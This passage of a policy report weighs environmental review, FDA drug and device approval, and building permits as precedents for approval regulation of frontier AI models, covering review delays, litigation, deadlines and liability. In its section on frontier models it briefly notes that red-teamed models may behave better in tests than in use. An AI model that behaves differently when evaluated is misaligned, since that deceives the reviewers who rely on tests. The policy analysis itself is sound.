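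The formula is only a rough guide to frontier AI. Few companies build frontier models, so a reviewer would see a small number of large applications and could ask developers for advance notice, which would make arrivals less random. But an agency that seemed large enough could still run out of capacity if rivals submitted at about the same time, or if a rule treated every substantial update as a new product and so produced many more applications.

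### A late release or a slower cycle

The effect of a delay of known length depends on whether development can continue during it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and each one needs a 30-day review. If the developer can build the next model while it waits, every release comes a month late, but releases are still six months apart. If it has to stop work during the review, each cycle takes seven months and the delays add up.

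| Generation | Month of release, no review | Review overlaps with work on the next model | Review halts that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| 6 | 36 | 37 | 42 |
| 20 | 120 | 121 | 140 |

After three years, a developer without any review has completed six generations. A developer whose reviews overlap with work on the next generation has also built six, although its customers must wait another month for the last. A developer that has to stop for each review has completed only about five. By the twentieth generation, overlapping review still delays release by one month, while stopping for each review delays it by 20 months. Critics who say that review slows progress and supporters who say that it only adds a month may be thinking of different kinds of review. Even a one-month delay could matter to a company with a narrow lead over its rivals.

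Many reviews would fall somewhere in between. A developer might keep training its next model but need half of its engineers to answer the reviewer's questions. If this delays the model by half a month, the cycle becomes six and a half months, and the developer completes about five and a half generations in three years. The pace of development depends on how much work on the next model the review displaces, not just on how long the review lasts.

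The same pause also slows development by a larger proportion when cycles are shorter. A 30-day halt reduces the number of generations per year by 14 per cent when the cycle takes six months, but by a third when it takes two. An overlapping review avoids this problem if the reviewer can keep up. For a developer on a six-month cycle, an eight-month review would delay the release schedule once, by a fixed amount, if the agency could examine two models at the same time. If it could examine only one, finished models would pile up, and the developer could release a new one only every eight months.

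## How much delay does environmental review cause, and where does it come from?

Environmental review in the United States is a good real-world check on these calculations because agencies have long done it and researchers have timed it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. It also covers private projects that need a federal permit. The legal scholar Bagley explains in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (2026) that the law doesn't require an agency to reduce the harm it finds or choose the least damaging option. For example, an agency that has properly studied the effects of a road through a forest may still build it.

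NEPA is therefore closer to disclosure than to approval regulation. No regulator can use it to refuse a project because of what the study found, but opponents can stop work for years by suing the agency over the quality of the study.

### From exclusion to lawsuit

An agency first decides how much study an action needs. The lightest option, a categorical exclusion, takes days or weeks and covers types of action that normally have no significant effect. If the agency isn't sure about the effects, it writes an environmental assessment. Review ends there if the assessment finds no significant impact. Otherwise the agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which examines the effects and alternatives in much more depth and involves the public more. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, lists highways, offshore wind farms and large mines among the projects that typically need a full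 statement. For these, the agency may skip the assessment and start on the statement.

Work on a full statement officially begins when the agency publishes a notice of intent and ends when it publishes the final version. Under the rules in force until 2025, the agency then had to wait at least 30 days before signing its decision.

Lawsuits are the next source of delay. Until December 2026 opponents had up to six years to sue, and a court that found the study inadequate could cancel the project's approval, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Courts are supposed to overturn only "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, but Bagley notes that agencies struggle to predict how a judge will apply this elastic standard. It is also unclear how much an agency must consider, so an opponent can always name another alternative that it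 should have examined.

The right to sue over an environmental review gives opponents something weaker than a veto, since an agency that loses can redo the study and approve the same project again. But a lawsuit can still delay the developer. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) puts the median length of litigation at 18 months, even if the opponent loses. Suppose a developer can't start building until the case ends, and each month of waiting costs it $2 million. Eighteen months would cost it $36 million, so it would be better off making concessions worth $30 million than going to court and winning. The opponent can therefore charge for its consent, much like the permit sellers in Buchanan and Yoon's car park.

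### How long reviews take

Very few federal actions need a full environmental impact statement. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analysed about 32,000 reviews of energy-related actions and found that 91 per cent were categorical exclusions. Across the whole government, exclusions and environmental assessments make up about 99 per cent of reviews, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. CEQ counted 1,903 full statements over those 15 years, or about 127 a year. Those statements cover many of the largest projects, so the share of reviews that are quick is a poor guide to the share of investment that gets a quick review.

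CEQ's newest figures show that full statements have become faster:

| Year of final statement | Median time from notice of intent | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Critics often give a higher number. Liscow, for example, writes that a review takes over four years on average. Both figures can be right, because a few very slow reviews raise the average but hardly affect the median. From 2010 to 2018, the time from notice of intent to signed decision had a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5. Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 statements within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A developer can't be sure in advance whether its review will be slow, so the slow cases may put off investors whose projects would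 have gone through quickly.

The figures have other limits. They include time when reviews were paused, which agencies haven't consistently recorded, and CEQ left out reviews that it knew agencies had cancelled. Some of those may have been for projects that developers abandoned because of the delay. A review that began in 2015 and ended in 2024 counts towards 2024, so each year's median partly reflects the rules and staffing of much earlier years.

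### How often opponents sue

Both sides of the debate cite studies of NEPA litigation that seem to contradict each other. The best known are *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023), *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank), and *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2019).

| Study | Sample | Result |
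|---|---|---|
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 major transport and energy projects that completed a federal environmental study in 2010–2018 | Opponents sued over 28 per cent before development |
| Breakthrough Institute | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Agencies won about 80 per cent; 4.2 years passed on average between the review's publication and the end of the appeal |
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 federal court opinions from 13 years | One NEPA decision in 450 led to litigation |

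The first and last results are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Suppose agencies complete 45,000 reviews in a year, of which 200 are full statements, and opponents file 100 lawsuits, 60 of them over full statements. Opponents have challenged one review in 450, but 30 per cent of the full statements. Ruple and Race's figure is a good guide to the litigation risk of an average federal action, such as a minor repair, but not of a new pipeline. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts their data in *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* but argues that they support reform.

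The Breakthrough Institute's sample covers only appeals, which are usually the second stage of litigation, so it leaves out every case that ended in a lower court, as the environmental law blog Legal Planet objects. Those cases were probably shorter, which would make 4.2 years too high for lawsuits in general. The figure also measures elapsed time, and a project loses that time only if the lawsuit stops it from going ahead. *The Procedural Hangover*, a later study by the institute, extended the work to over 1,400 cases from district and appeals courts. Legal Planet, in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), called that version better but still significantly flawed. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) also counts fewer appeals than the institute, listing 234 rulings for the decade in which the institute found 387.

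A more direct way to measure delay is to compare projects that faced lawsuits with projects that didn't. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) does this for renewable energy. According to Joule Post, it found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full environmental impact statements were challenged in court. Challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others. But the 15-month gap may overstate the delay caused by the lawsuits, because people tend to sue over controversial projects, which might have been slow anyway.

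### Where the time goes

If opponents sue over 28 per cent of major projects and each lawsuit delays its project by 18 months, litigation directly adds about five months to the average major project. That is much less than the 26 months that the median full statement took in 2024. This rough estimate combines figures from different samples and assumes that every lawsuit halts its project, but it suggests that the study takes up most of the time.

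Fear of the courts may be one reason environmental studies take so long. An agency that expects a lawsuit can protect itself by examining more alternatives and writing more pages. Bennon and Wilson, in a passage quoted in *High litigation rates for energy projects* (2023), call this "litigation proofing". They say contentious studies tend to grow to many thousands of pages, although CEQ has recommended page limits since 1978. Bagley concludes that such defensive measures, by agencies and developers, account for most of the cost of federal permitting. This is an expert's judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and no study has measured the share. Bagley also says existing research can't reliably estimate the total burden, partly because it misses projects that nobody proposed and partly because officials might do some of the same work without the law.

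Staff shortages cause delays that look the same from outside as delays from other causes. Wright (2026), in a draft paper on clean energy, argues that overloaded agencies can delay projects even when they eventually approve them. Research summarised in the University of Utah's *Agency Action & Permitting Publications* describes capacity problems at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the government's land. It also found that better coordination between agencies helped under FAST-41, a federal programme for complex projects. If projects are late because they are waiting for reviewers, shorter documents will help only to the extent that they free up reviewers' time.

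Applicants cause some of the delay, for example by changing their plans or running short of money. CEQ lists applicants, agencies and Congress among those who may hold up a review, but its data don't show how much delay each one causes. It found that agencies took a median of 2.8 months to sign a decision after finishing the environmental impact statement, though its rules required a wait of only 30 days. CEQ took this as a sign that something other than the rules was delaying decisions.

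Other permits add to the delay, and one requirement can trigger others. In Bagley's example, a private developer who needs to fill in part of a wetland must get a Clean Water Act permit, which triggers NEPA, a review of historic sites and, if the project may affect a protected species, a consultation about that species. Power plants also wait to connect to the grid. Plants built between 2018 and 2024 took a median of about 4.5 years from requesting a connection to starting operation, according to figures that Joule Post cites. If a two-year environmental review runs alongside a four-year wait for the grid, abolishing the review may not make the plant open any sooner.

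*Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) rejects the view that federal review causes most delays. Earlier research by Adelman supports this position, finding that fewer than 5 per cent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement. But that figure covers only finished projects, so it leaves out any that review deterred. About 95 per cent of installed solar capacity is on private land, where most projects don't trigger NEPA. Some developers may have chosen private land to avoid review, which would be displacement, while others may have found better sites there. Nobody appears to have measured how many chose it for each reason.

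### Highway costs and citizens' objections

Some researchers make the wider claim that building became more expensive in the United States because citizens gained more power to object. The main evidence is about highways. A mile of interstate highway cost three times as much to build in the 1980s as in the 1960s (Liscow 2025, *The law and economics of permitting*), and the increase coincided with the passage of NEPA. Liscow and the economist Leah Brooks, who studied these costs together, suggest that governments began to spend more on each mile partly in response to citizens' demands.

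The timing fits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of NEPA. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare with. Congress also passed other major environmental laws in the same period, and Americans became richer, which may have made them willing to pay for less intrusive roads. Brooks and Liscow call this part of their evidence suggestive. The higher spending also wasn't all waste if some of it spared a neighbourhood or a river. The highway record is a reasonable sign that objections can be expensive, but not an estimate of what environmental review costs.

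### What review improves

Before NEPA, according to Dobkin, the Department of Transportation was known to build highways along the shortest line between two points, without regard for the environment. The law required agencies to consider other routes and what the shortest one would destroy. Even Liscow, who proposes reforms, accepts that NEPA "has done a lot of good", according to Brookings' summary.

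Environmental organisations win NEPA cases at higher rates than other plaintiffs, according to the University of Utah's *Agency Action Permitting*, which infers that they aren't suing frivolously just to delay development. Agencies win about 80 per cent of appeals, but judges find something wrong in a fair number of the rest. These rulings address whether the agency studied a project's effects properly, so they don't show whether the project was harmful or whether the study led anyone to change it.

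The largest benefits of environmental review probably come before any lawsuit, when engineers move a road or drop a bad site because they know they will have to describe the damage in public. These changes are hard to count, so there is much better data on how long reviews take than on how much harm they prevent. AI safety checkpoints could easily have the same gap in their data unless reviewers record the faults that developers fix before and during testing.

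Agencies can also save some of this time without giving up the study by reviewing a whole programme once and then writing a shorter, "tiered" review for each project within it. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered statements were faster than standard ones, although their comparison leaves out the time spent on the original programme review. Only about 12 per cent of the assessments and full statements in their decarbonisation sample were programmatic or tiered. An AI agency could similarly review a family of models that share most of their training and then examine only what changed in each version.

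### Deadlines, page limits and the courts

Congress tried to speed up reviews in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. The act gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish a full environmental impact statement, and it limited the length of both documents. It also required agencies to report missed deadlines to Congress each year.

The deadlines can't explain most of the improvement in CEQ's figures. The median time had already fallen from 3.6 years to 2.5 by 2021, two years before Congress acted. In 2024, 59 per cent of full statements still took longer than two years, though many of them had begun before the deadline existed. CEQ said in January 2025 that it was too early to measure the deadlines' effect. An agency can also shorten the official time without finishing any sooner, by doing more of its work before it publishes the notice of intent.

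The page limits have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that 83 per cent of assessments completed after the 2023 law were within 75 pages, but 35 per cent of full statements still exceeded 300 pages. They did not measure appendices, so agencies may have shortened some documents by moving material there.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, the Supreme Court tried to reduce agencies' incentive to write such long reviews. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh told judges to defer to agencies and said that citizens may not use NEPA to block a project over the effects of other, separate projects, in this case oil drilling and refining. Justice Sotomayor's concurring opinion, summarised in Babst Calland's *Supreme Court Scales Back Scope of NEPA Review on Some Projects*,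 relied instead on the railway regulator's lack of authority over drilling and refining. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of later rulings, found that lower courts were consistently deferring to agencies, with a handful of exceptions. The review documents a change in how judges behave, but it doesn't establish whether agencies now write shorter studies, and officials who remember the exceptions may go on writing defensively.

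Under the Trump administration, CEQ withdrew its NEPA regulations in April 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026 (National Law Review, *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations*, 2026). Over 60 agencies have since revised or begun revising their own procedures. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) reports 195 newly adopted categorical exclusions, along with emergency procedures that can permit energy and mining projects in under 28 days. It gives examples of quick reviews but no median times, so it is hard to tell how much faster a typical project has become. Categorical exclusions save time by removing most of the study, which also removes most of the chance to find a problem.

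The biggest and most recent change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Unions and the clean energy industry were on one side of the dispute that preceded it, and environmental and tribal groups were on the other, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Joule Post reports that opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years, and that they must have raised the issue during the public comment period. A court that finds a review flawed can only send it back to the agency for correction, and the project may proceed in the meantime. Cases now go directly to appeals courts, although lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubt that this alone will speed up results.

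Bagley predicted a month before the signing that time limits on reviews and lawsuits would accomplish little, and that only reforms that changed the risk from judicial review would matter much. If that is right, the 150-day limit will have less effect than the new remedy. Opponents had power because a project usually had to wait while the agency corrected its study, and now the project goes ahead by default. A similar rule for AI would let a company release a model while it redid a faulty safety test. That would remove most of the delay a lawsuit can cause, but the correction may come too late, as when an agency finishes correcting its study of a wetland after the developer has filled it in.

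## What did drug approval do to the supply, speed and safety of new medicines?

Drug approval is a much closer precedent for approval regulation of AI than environmental review is, because the FDA can refuse to let a company sell a medicine, while environmental review only makes an agency study a project. Economists have argued for half a century about how many useful drugs the approval process has kept from patients, and Congress and the FDA have changed the rules often enough that researchers can compare stricter and lighter review.

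### From the first trial to the pharmacy

A company normally tests a new drug on animals first. To begin human trials, it must get the FDA to accept the drug as an "Investigational New Drug". In Phase I, researchers look for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease. In Phases II and III, they give the drug to patients to find out whether it is safe and effective. The company then submits a new drug application, a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug. Even after approval, the agency can demand more trials, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA sees the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company does, though in less detail, so it already knows a lot about a drug by the time the dossier arrives.

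Much of this system dates from the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Before then, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA decided within 180 days that the application didn't show it to be safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) describes three changes: companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, the FDA could stop or alter their clinical trials, and the 180-day limit was removed. Without that limit, a drug stayed off the market if the FDA did nothing, instead of going on sale automatically.

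The law began as an attempt to stop companies from charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value, and it probably passed only because of thalidomide, which caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA's existing checkpoint on sales had kept thalidomide off the American market, but some American doctors had received the drug for experimental use, which the government hardly regulated. The alarm was about what companies could do before they reached the checkpoint.

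### How many drugs did the 1962 law cost?

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. Peltzman separated new chemical entities, which contain a single chemical never sold before, from other new drugs, which were mostly combinations of existing ones.

| Average per year, rounded | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
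| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new chemical entities from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs that companies had already introduced. With figures for later years, the model predicted about 41 a year. Companies introduced about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 to the law.

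One objection is that the decline started earlier. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 but only 27 in the year before the amendments took hold, a drop that doesn't show in the table's four-year averages. Peltzman replied that changes in the size of the drug market explain almost all of that earlier fall, and that the model predicts a recovery after 1962 that did not happen. The reply is reasonable, but the model rests on only 15 yearly observations and can't distinguish the law's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. For example, companies and doctors may have become more cautious after thalidomide, or chemists may have run out of easy discoveries.

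A comparison with Britain helps test the second possibility, because British companies drew on the same science. Using figures collected by Wardell, Peltzman calculated that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The ratio fell by 54 per cent, compared with the 66 per cent that the model implies for 1966–71. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also sold in America and would have dropped some drugs that weren't worth testing to American standards. Critics of the FDA came to call the American shortfall the "drug lag".

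The other main reply to Peltzman is that the missing drugs were of little value. The law was meant to get rid of useless drugs, and a former medical director of a drug company had told the Senate that companies "market so many of their failures". But the law doesn't seem to have been very selective. Between 1951–62 and 1963–70, new chemical entities fell by 61 per cent and other new drugs by 68 per cent. New chemical entities included almost all the important breakthroughs, so a more selective law should have produced a bigger gap between the two declines, although the totals can't be used to judge how good the missing chemicals would have been.

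Peltzman estimated what new drugs were worth to the people who bought them, then checked the result against experts' evaluations of the drugs. Both methods suggested that patients lost far more from the absence of effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The estimated net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. But sales are a doubtful measure of value if companies had been misleading doctors, which was the reason for the 1962 law, so the check against expert opinion is important. The estimate also leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate study, so it doesn't count any disasters the law prevented. The evidence that the law left patients worse off overall is much weaker than the evidence that it reduced the number of new drugs, which is fairly strong.

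Approval could, in principle, have increased innovation. Buyers have little reason to trust a company's claims about its own product, and a private tester would struggle to make money because people who hadn't paid could still use its findings. A trusted public reviewer might therefore raise demand for new drugs by more than it raises their cost. Peltzman considered this possibility, but any such effect was too small to prevent the fall. The balance could be different for AI if many businesses are avoiding it because they don't trust the developers' own tests.

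### Paying for speed

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies would pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA would accept deadlines, which it had lacked for two decades. According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), the agency has six months to review a priority drug and, since 1997, ten months to review most others.

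Reviews became faster. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drug applications within ten months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. Since the money and the deadlines arrived together, it is hard to tell how much each helped. Extra staff could plausibly explain a lot of the improvement, because a small increase in capacity can greatly shorten a queue.

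The economists Philipson and Sun estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee law produced gains worth $18–31 billion. They put the cost of any reduction in drug safety at $5.6–16.6 billion at most. Even the lowest gain and the highest cost leave a net gain of $1.4 billion. This suggests that the old delays were expensive and that most of the extra waiting added little safety.

The deadlines themselves may have made drugs less safe. In a 2008 study described in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared 97 drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with 216 others. Of the first group, 14 per cent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind of warning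 on a drug label. Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could show, for any single drug, that two more months would have made the difference.

The FDA disputed the figures and said it couldn't replicate them. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, the drugs in the comparison group were unusual. Carpenter then admitted some mistakes but said the FDA's records had errors too. In the revised data, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The difference had shrunk from more than fourfold to threefold.

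Even a correct count would not show that deadlines caused the harm, because reviewers probably take longest over the drugs that worry them, and those drugs may be riskier with or without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this in 2012 by studying a longer period, using several measures of safety and statistically matching similar drugs. They found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines and that those approvals again had more problems afterwards. They took data from the FDA's advisory committees as a sign that reviewers were rushing the last steps, such as writing warnings and planning how to manage known risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link was no longer robust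 or statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter had already conceded errors in the first study. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the deadlines made approved drugs less safe.

A broader comparison, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), found 26.7 warnings and withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, up from 21.2 per 100 before it. This doesn't settle whether faster approval made drugs less safe, because the FDA may have become readier to issue warnings and the later drugs may have differed in other ways.

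Carpenter and colleagues also explain why a deadline might distort a regulator's judgement. Everyone can see at once when an agency misses a deadline, while the damage from a poor approval may take years to appear and may never be traceable to haste. A regulator without a deadline is tempted to delay, because people blame it for a dangerous drug but rarely for a good one that arrives late. A deadline can correct that delay but lead to hasty approvals. More reviewers can shorten the wait without forcing anyone to decide before they are ready.

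### Which products do companies stop developing?

Counts of new drugs don't show which kinds of drugs companies gave up on. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this question for cancer in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*. Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials of early-stage treatments or prevention, because researchers don't have to wait as long to see who survives. They found that private research favoured projects with short trials, and estimated that the life-years at stake were worth a great deal.

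Patents are one possible reason. Suppose a company takes out a 20-year patent just before its trials begin. If the trials take three years, it can sell the drug under patent for 17, but if they take 12, it has only eight. Budish and colleagues also consider short-termism, meaning that companies give too little weight to distant profits. They examine three remedies: research subsidies, patent changes, and "surrogate endpoints", early signs such as tumour growth that can stand in for survival. Carpenter and Ezell report that in some areas of medicine the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, although researchers still argue about how well this works. The FDA isn't responsible for all the delay, since even a company with no regulator would need years to learn whether a drug prevents cancer.

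AI developers rely less on patents, but their models also have a limited commercial life. If a model is worth selling for a year before better ones replace it, a six-month test would use up half that time. Developers would then have more reason to work on products they could quickly show to be safe.

Being first can also be costly. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in approval than the devices that followed it. A delay of that length added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. One explanation may be that the FDA hadn't yet worked out what evidence to ask for, and competitors benefited from what was learned during the first review. Earlier studies of drugs had found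 that early entrants had a regulatory advantage, so being first doesn't always mean a slower approval.

### What happened when devices moved to lighter review

The best evidence on relaxing review also comes from medical devices, because the FDA has moved some types to a less regulated category but not other, similar types. Class III devices need clinical trials and formal approval, at an average cost of $75 million. For Class II, a company has to show that its device is similar to one already on sale. This process costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. A Class I manufacturer only has to register its facility, and the FDA processes the registration in less than a month.

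*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied medical devices that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class, such as soft contact lenses (Class III to Class II) and ventilator tubing (Class II to Class I). It compared them with several groups of devices that weren't moved at the time, including some that had looked similar beforehand and some that the FDA moved later. The moved devices and the comparison devices had followed similar trends before the changes, which makes it more likely that the changes caused any differences that followed.

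| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up 200% | Up 40% |
| Entry by firms with no earlier approved device | Up tenfold | Up 200% |
| Prices of procedures that use the device | No measurable change | Down 25% |
| Reported harm | No significant increase | Significant fall |

These percentages are so large partly because they start from small numbers. Fiedler points out in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that, after a move from Class III to Class II, the flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Patents rose by 15 a year from a base of eight. The increases are still large enough to suggest that full approval had been deterring a lot of work, especially by small companies with little experience of the FDA.

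Fiedler describes the changes in reported harm after devices moved from Class III to Class II as mixed and somewhat noisy, so a real increase could have gone undetected. Rogers found in an early draft that hospitalisations linked to those devices rose, although deaths and life-threatening events didn't change, according to ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023). In the newest version, Rogers (2025) maintains that severe incidents do not increase, and finds that they decline for mature technologies and where manufacturers face more liability.

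Harm fell after the FDA stopped reviewing devices, and Rogers's explanation is that liability took over from review. The law had generally protected manufacturers of reviewed devices from lawsuits, and they lost this protection when a device moved to Class I. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved most at large companies, which have more to lose in court because they can't escape a big claim through bankruptcy as easily as a small company can. And when the FDA later deregulated devices whose makers already lacked the protection, safety didn't change noticeably. Liability would replace review less well for AI if the harm from a model were so large that even a big developer couldn't pay for it.

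Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class II to Class I produces benefits of $53 million a year. Extending the policy to every Class II device could produce up to $132 billion a year, but that figure is speculative, since it equals 77 per cent of everything Americans spend on medical devices. All the devices studied were established types, and for many of the moves to Class I the FDA had deliberately picked types with few reported incidents. Rogers accepts that the case for testing before sale is stronger for potentially dangerous, groundbreaking products. The study is therefore a good argument for relaxing a checkpoint as safety data accumulate, but not for omitting it when a product is new.

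### Could the same system work for frontier models?

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined what makes approval workable for medicines and whether AI meets the same conditions. They thought that AI might not yet meet them but could in future. The four conditions that matter most here are that the regulator can identify the product, measure its risks, observe tests and enforce bans.

A drug is easy to identify because every pill contains the same molecule, so data from thousands of patients describe one product. A frontier model may exist in many versions, with different training, safeguards and surrounding software, and an incident with one version may be weak evidence of the risks of another. Developers are easier to identify because few companies can afford to train a frontier model in 2026, although cheaper training or heavy modification of open-weight models could add many more. Companies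 that only adapt a model may also change its risks without having the access or expertise to test it properly.

The largest gap is in measuring risk, which Carpenter and Ezell considered perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug regulators know from long experience to check for liver and heart damage, and they can count the patients who suffer it. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Testers instead rely heavily on "red teaming", in which they try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Reviewers in 2026 can reduce the problem by testing for a short list of dangers, as Anthropic's plan would, because it is easier to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack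 than to estimate the chance of a disaster. They would then base a refusal on what the model can do, and would still rely largely on judgement to decide how likely harm is.

Companies can hardly run a drug trial in secret, because they need the FDA's permission, hospitals and patients. Even so, the FDA struggles to make them complete the further research they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. Banks face much closer supervision, with more than 60,000 examiners across US government agencies in 2022. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model on its own computers and keep quiet about a bad result. By late 2026, five leading developers had agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, and Illinois had made outside evaluation compulsory, so testing is easier to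 observe than it was in 2024. But the CAISI agreements are voluntary, and Kwon and Casper found that nobody independently verifies what companies report about internal use under the laws in California and New York.

AI developers share one incentive with drug companies. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will review the next one. Frontier developers also depend on a steady supply of new models, and a company that hid a test result might face a tougher review the next time.

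Bans on unapproved drugs work partly because other institutions help enforce them. Doctors decide what to prescribe, insurers usually pay only for recognised treatments, and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal producers. AI has fewer such gatekeepers, although cloud companies can sometimes detect a large training run. In 2026 a government could fairly easily stop a well-known domestic company from selling API access to a model. Stopping the same company from using the model internally would be harder, and stopping people from downloading an open-weight model published abroad would be harder still.

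Supporters of approval regulation accept that some of this groundwork should come first. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for serious consideration of an approval system for frontier AI, but recommends several steps for governments to take before applying one. Carpenter and Ezell likewise suggest that regulators could use lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, to learn how to define a model and check a test. American drug regulation developed this way over most of a century, often in response to disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI could be hard to recover from, and that a regulator that waited to learn from them might be too late.

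## Do discretionary permits slow building more than fixed rules do?

The FDA judges each drug individually, so it can refuse a drug even after the company completes every required trial. Cities often judge building projects the same way. Under discretionary approval, a public body such as a planning commission votes on each project, often after bargaining with the developer. By-right approval instead requires officials to grant a permit to any project that meets written standards. It is still a checkpoint, and its standards can be strict.

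### Apartments in Los Angeles

*Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2022) examined roughly 350 apartment projects in Los Angeles that received permits between January 2018 and March 2020. Projects approved under fixed rules, or "by right", got their permits 28 per cent faster than those that needed discretionary approval, after accounting for differences between projects and neighbourhoods. Their approval times also varied less, which makes it easier for a developer to plan and borrow. Los Angeles allows a fairer comparison than most cities, which reserve by-right approval for small projects that would probably move quickly anyway. In 2017 it began a programme called Transit Oriented Communities, which let many large apartment projects near public transport use by-right approval too.

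In an earlier brief on the same research, Manville, Gray and Phillips (2022), in *By Transit, By-Right*, give the median approval time for each route:

| | By-right | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the transit programme | 434 days | 487 days |
| Outside the programme | 492 days | 731 days |

Discretionary review inside the programme took about as long as ordinary by-right approval, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between projects. The programme had simplified the review for many projects that still needed it. A city can therefore save a lot of time while keeping discretionary review. The programme's projects were also larger on average and reserved more of their homes for people on low incomes, so the speed did not come from asking developers for less.

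Even the fastest route took well over a year, so building in a slow city is still slow with by-right approval. Soltas and Gruber (2026) estimate that a midsize apartment complex takes about twice as long to build in Los Angeles as in Raleigh, North Carolina, or Fort Worth, Texas.

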